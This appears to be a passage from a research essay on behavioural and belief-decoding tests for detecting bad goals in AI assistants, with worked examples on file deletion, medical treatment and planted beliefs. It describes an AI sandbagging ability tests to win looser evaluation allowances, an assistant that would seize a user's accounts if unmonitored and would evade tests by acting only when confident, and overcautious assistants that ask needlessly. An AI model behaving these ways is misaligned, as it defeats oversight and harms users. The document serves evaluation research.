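Llama's preference for the letter A shows that a model can fail the test without having a bad goal. Limited computation, randomness, caution and rule-following can also cause failures. A tester can allow for each of these, but every allowance also lets some actions pass that should fail.

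**Limited computation.** Bellot and colleagues model a limited agent as one that reliably rejects an option only when another is better by more than some amount λ. The test can allow for this by setting its tolerance to λ. If λ is 3 and the log is unavailable, every deletion at a credence of 0.95 or more passes. The allowance would be more precise if testers measured the assistant's abilities on separate tasks and compared its choice with the best one those abilities permit. But Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with bad goals might fail a safety evaluation on purpose. If it also did badly on the ability tests, it would be given a larger allowance.

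Okcu et al. and Arghal et al. each ran their model at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its choice of each word partly random. After reasoning, the model gave its chosen move a probability of nearly 1, so that probability didn't reflect the randomness in the earlier steps. Arghal et al. instead counted how often the model chose each move over repeated runs. Averaging the gap over repeated runs allows for randomness but can hide rare bad acts. If an assistant makes a choice with a gap of 3 in one run out of 100 and has no gap in the others, its average gap is only 0.03, whether the choice was a slip or deliberate.

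An assistant can fail the test by being more cautious than its user. At a credence of 0.99, deleting is slightly better for the user than asking. An assistant that counts every loss three times as heavily as the user does will ask at any credence below about 0.993, so it asks here and fails with a gap of 1. The tester could allow extra weight on losses, but an assistant that needlessly asked its user about nearly every folder might then pass. Allowing less weight would be worse, because it could justify deleting at 0.95.

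An assistant can fail the test because it obeys a rule. Suppose the user has said never to delete anything without asking. At a credence of 0.995, deleting is worth 9.45 and asking is worth 7.95, so the test fails an assistant that obeys and passes one that deletes without asking. Removing forbidden actions from the list of options fixes this, but someone must then decide which rules count. For example, a rule against interrupting the user would remove asking from the list, and deleting at a credence of 0.95 would then pass. It seems safest to accept only rules that the principal set before the decision.

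Any action can pass the test if enough allowances are made. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that for any behaviour and any set of values, some planning procedure leads from the values to the behaviour. The proof is trivial because the procedure can ignore the values and always produce that behaviour. Perfectly helpful behaviour could even come from an agent that wants to harm its user but always picks the worst action by its own standards.

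Smolin and Wilder faced the same danger when they inferred a single degree of belief from each model's answers. They point out that one number can encode any behaviour if the link between belief and choice is flexible enough. They therefore used a simple link and tested it on held-out answers, where more flexible links did not predict noticeably better. A tester could similarly estimate the allowances from unrelated decisions and fix them before seeing the action under test.

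### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

The tester also chooses which states, options and utilities to include. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such choices make it impossible to measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a modelling framework fits a system, rather than revealing a goal inside it.

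A mouse looking for cheese in a maze might want this piece or any piece, to eat it now or later, or just to stop being hungry. We can always describe a goal in more detail, and the mouse's behaviour may fit many of the descriptions equally well. Likewise, an assistant that keeps a folder may be trying to protect the user's records or to avoid complaints.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system solves the problem. Different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese.

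One experiment trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the decoded-belief test, because separately trained networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order. A probe that reads the activations of a single network doesn't have this problem.

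The verdict does depend on the tester's choices, but that needn't make it arbitrary. The tester states a utility function and measures the gap relative to it, so the decoded-belief test doesn't have to discover the assistant's one true goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends measures of goal-directedness because they make the interpretation explicit. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent, even a thermostat, depends on a choice of reference frame. A train's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but once we have chosen, we can still get the speed wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings.

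We can also compare interpretations by how well they predict new choices. Smolin and Wilder fitted their model to two subject areas and used it to predict decisions in a third. For the most capable AI models, it ranked nearly all pairs of cases correctly. An interpretation that the observer had merely imposed would be unlikely to predict decisions this well.

However, good predictions don't show which values are the agent's own. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that a good fit shows only that behaviour comes close to maximising some objective. The hypothesis that the apple-making AI gives people what they want predicts its behaviour perfectly until people want oranges. This part of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection still holds, and it applies to inferring that the assistant is aligned because it passed.

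### What decoded beliefs add to behaviour

Bellot and colleagues prove limits on what an observer can predict about an agent when its environment changes. The limits hold even under the favourable conditions of their main results, where the agent maximises a known utility and has learned exactly what its actions do in its training environment.

The medical AI's new patients take a second drug that has fixed their blood pressure. For these patients, the AI's past behaviour shows only that it thinks treatment 1 is between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than treatment 0, on a scale where success is worth 1. Watching the AI in more environments can narrow this range. But if the AI knows that something has changed but doesn't know how, its past behaviour can't rule out any choice.

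Decoded beliefs would lift some of these limits:

| What past behaviour leaves open | Would decoded beliefs settle it? |
| --- | --- |
| Which treatment the AI expects to work better after a known change | Yes, if they include the expected result of each treatment |
| What the AI thinks an unspecified change has done | Yes, if they include how it thinks the world now works |
| Whether the AI thinks its decision is fair | Only if they include what it thinks would have happened had the person belonged to another group |
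| Whether the AI pursues a substitute for the intended goal | No |
| How large a difference in utility the AI ignores | No |

Decoding only the belief that the patient's blood pressure is fixed would not distinguish the two accounts of the disease in the first row, since it is fixed in both. Fairness is even harder to judge from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues show that an AI's actions are always compatible with it believing that it is perfectly fair, where fairness is measured by comparing each person's outcome with the one they would have had in another group.

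Even if we could decode an AI's beliefs perfectly, we would still be uncertain about its goal. Suppose the medical AI has its own idea of health, and at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the intended measure are also healthy by the AI's. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the range then widens to span from 0.64 worse to 0.82 better. If we know nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, past behaviour doesn't narrow the range at all.

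The tester also has to decode the beliefs in the new environment, because beliefs decoded during training can't show what the AI will conclude about the new patients. Decoded beliefs are therefore more useful for explaining a decision as it happens than for predicting it months ahead.

### A more informative series of tests

A single decision leaves most of these explanations open, but they make different predictions when the tester changes the situation. Consider the stakes. If losing a needed folder costs the user L, deleting beats asking when the credence that it is unused is above 1 − 2/L. The table shows when three assistants would start deleting without asking:

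| Loss if the folder is needed | Uses the user's values | Gives lost files a tenth of their weight | Follows a rule to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Above 0.90 | At any credence above 0 | Never |
| 100 | Above 0.98 | Above 0.80 | Never |
| 1,000 | Above 0.998 | Above 0.98 | Never |

The first two assistants behave identically in every row at a credence of 0.999, but at a credence of 0.95 and a loss of 100, the first asks and the second deletes. The tester should also state the same stakes in different ways, as Smolin and Wilder did, to check that the assistant isn't just reacting to the wording.

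The tester should also vary whether the user's interests conflict with the assistant's suspected aim. For example, the best option for the user could let the assistant finish sooner in one version of a task and delay it in another. If the two versions are equally difficult, more failures in the second would suggest that the assistant cares too much about finishing.

Planting a belief can help distinguish between aims that normally lead to the same actions. For example, a tester could convince the apple-making AI that people now want oranges. If it keeps making apples, it was not acting on what it thought people wanted.

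The tester has to check that the model adopted the planted belief. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt could make a model play a historical figure convincingly with little change in the truth probes' readings. Realistic evidence, such as an edited access log, may work better than telling the model to play a role.

Training can plant more durable beliefs. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that trained beliefs persisted in all 30 combinations of model and setting, at 44% to 88% of their original strength. Models trained to believe they were worthless usually stated their own needs less often than models trained to believe they were worthy. But negative beliefs of any kind also changed other behaviour, such as how readily the models gave up on hard problems. A tester should therefore compare a planted belief with another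 that is equally positive or negative.

The assistant that would take over its user's accounts is harder to expose. The tester would have to make it believe that its chance of success was above 0.37, for example by convincing it that nobody was monitoring the accounts. A probe could show whether the assistant believed this, and the tester could discard runs where the assistant suspected a trap. But if the assistant valued getting caught at −5,000 instead of −50, it would not act until its credence in success reached about 0.98. It could then pass the whole series because the testers never made it confident enough to act.
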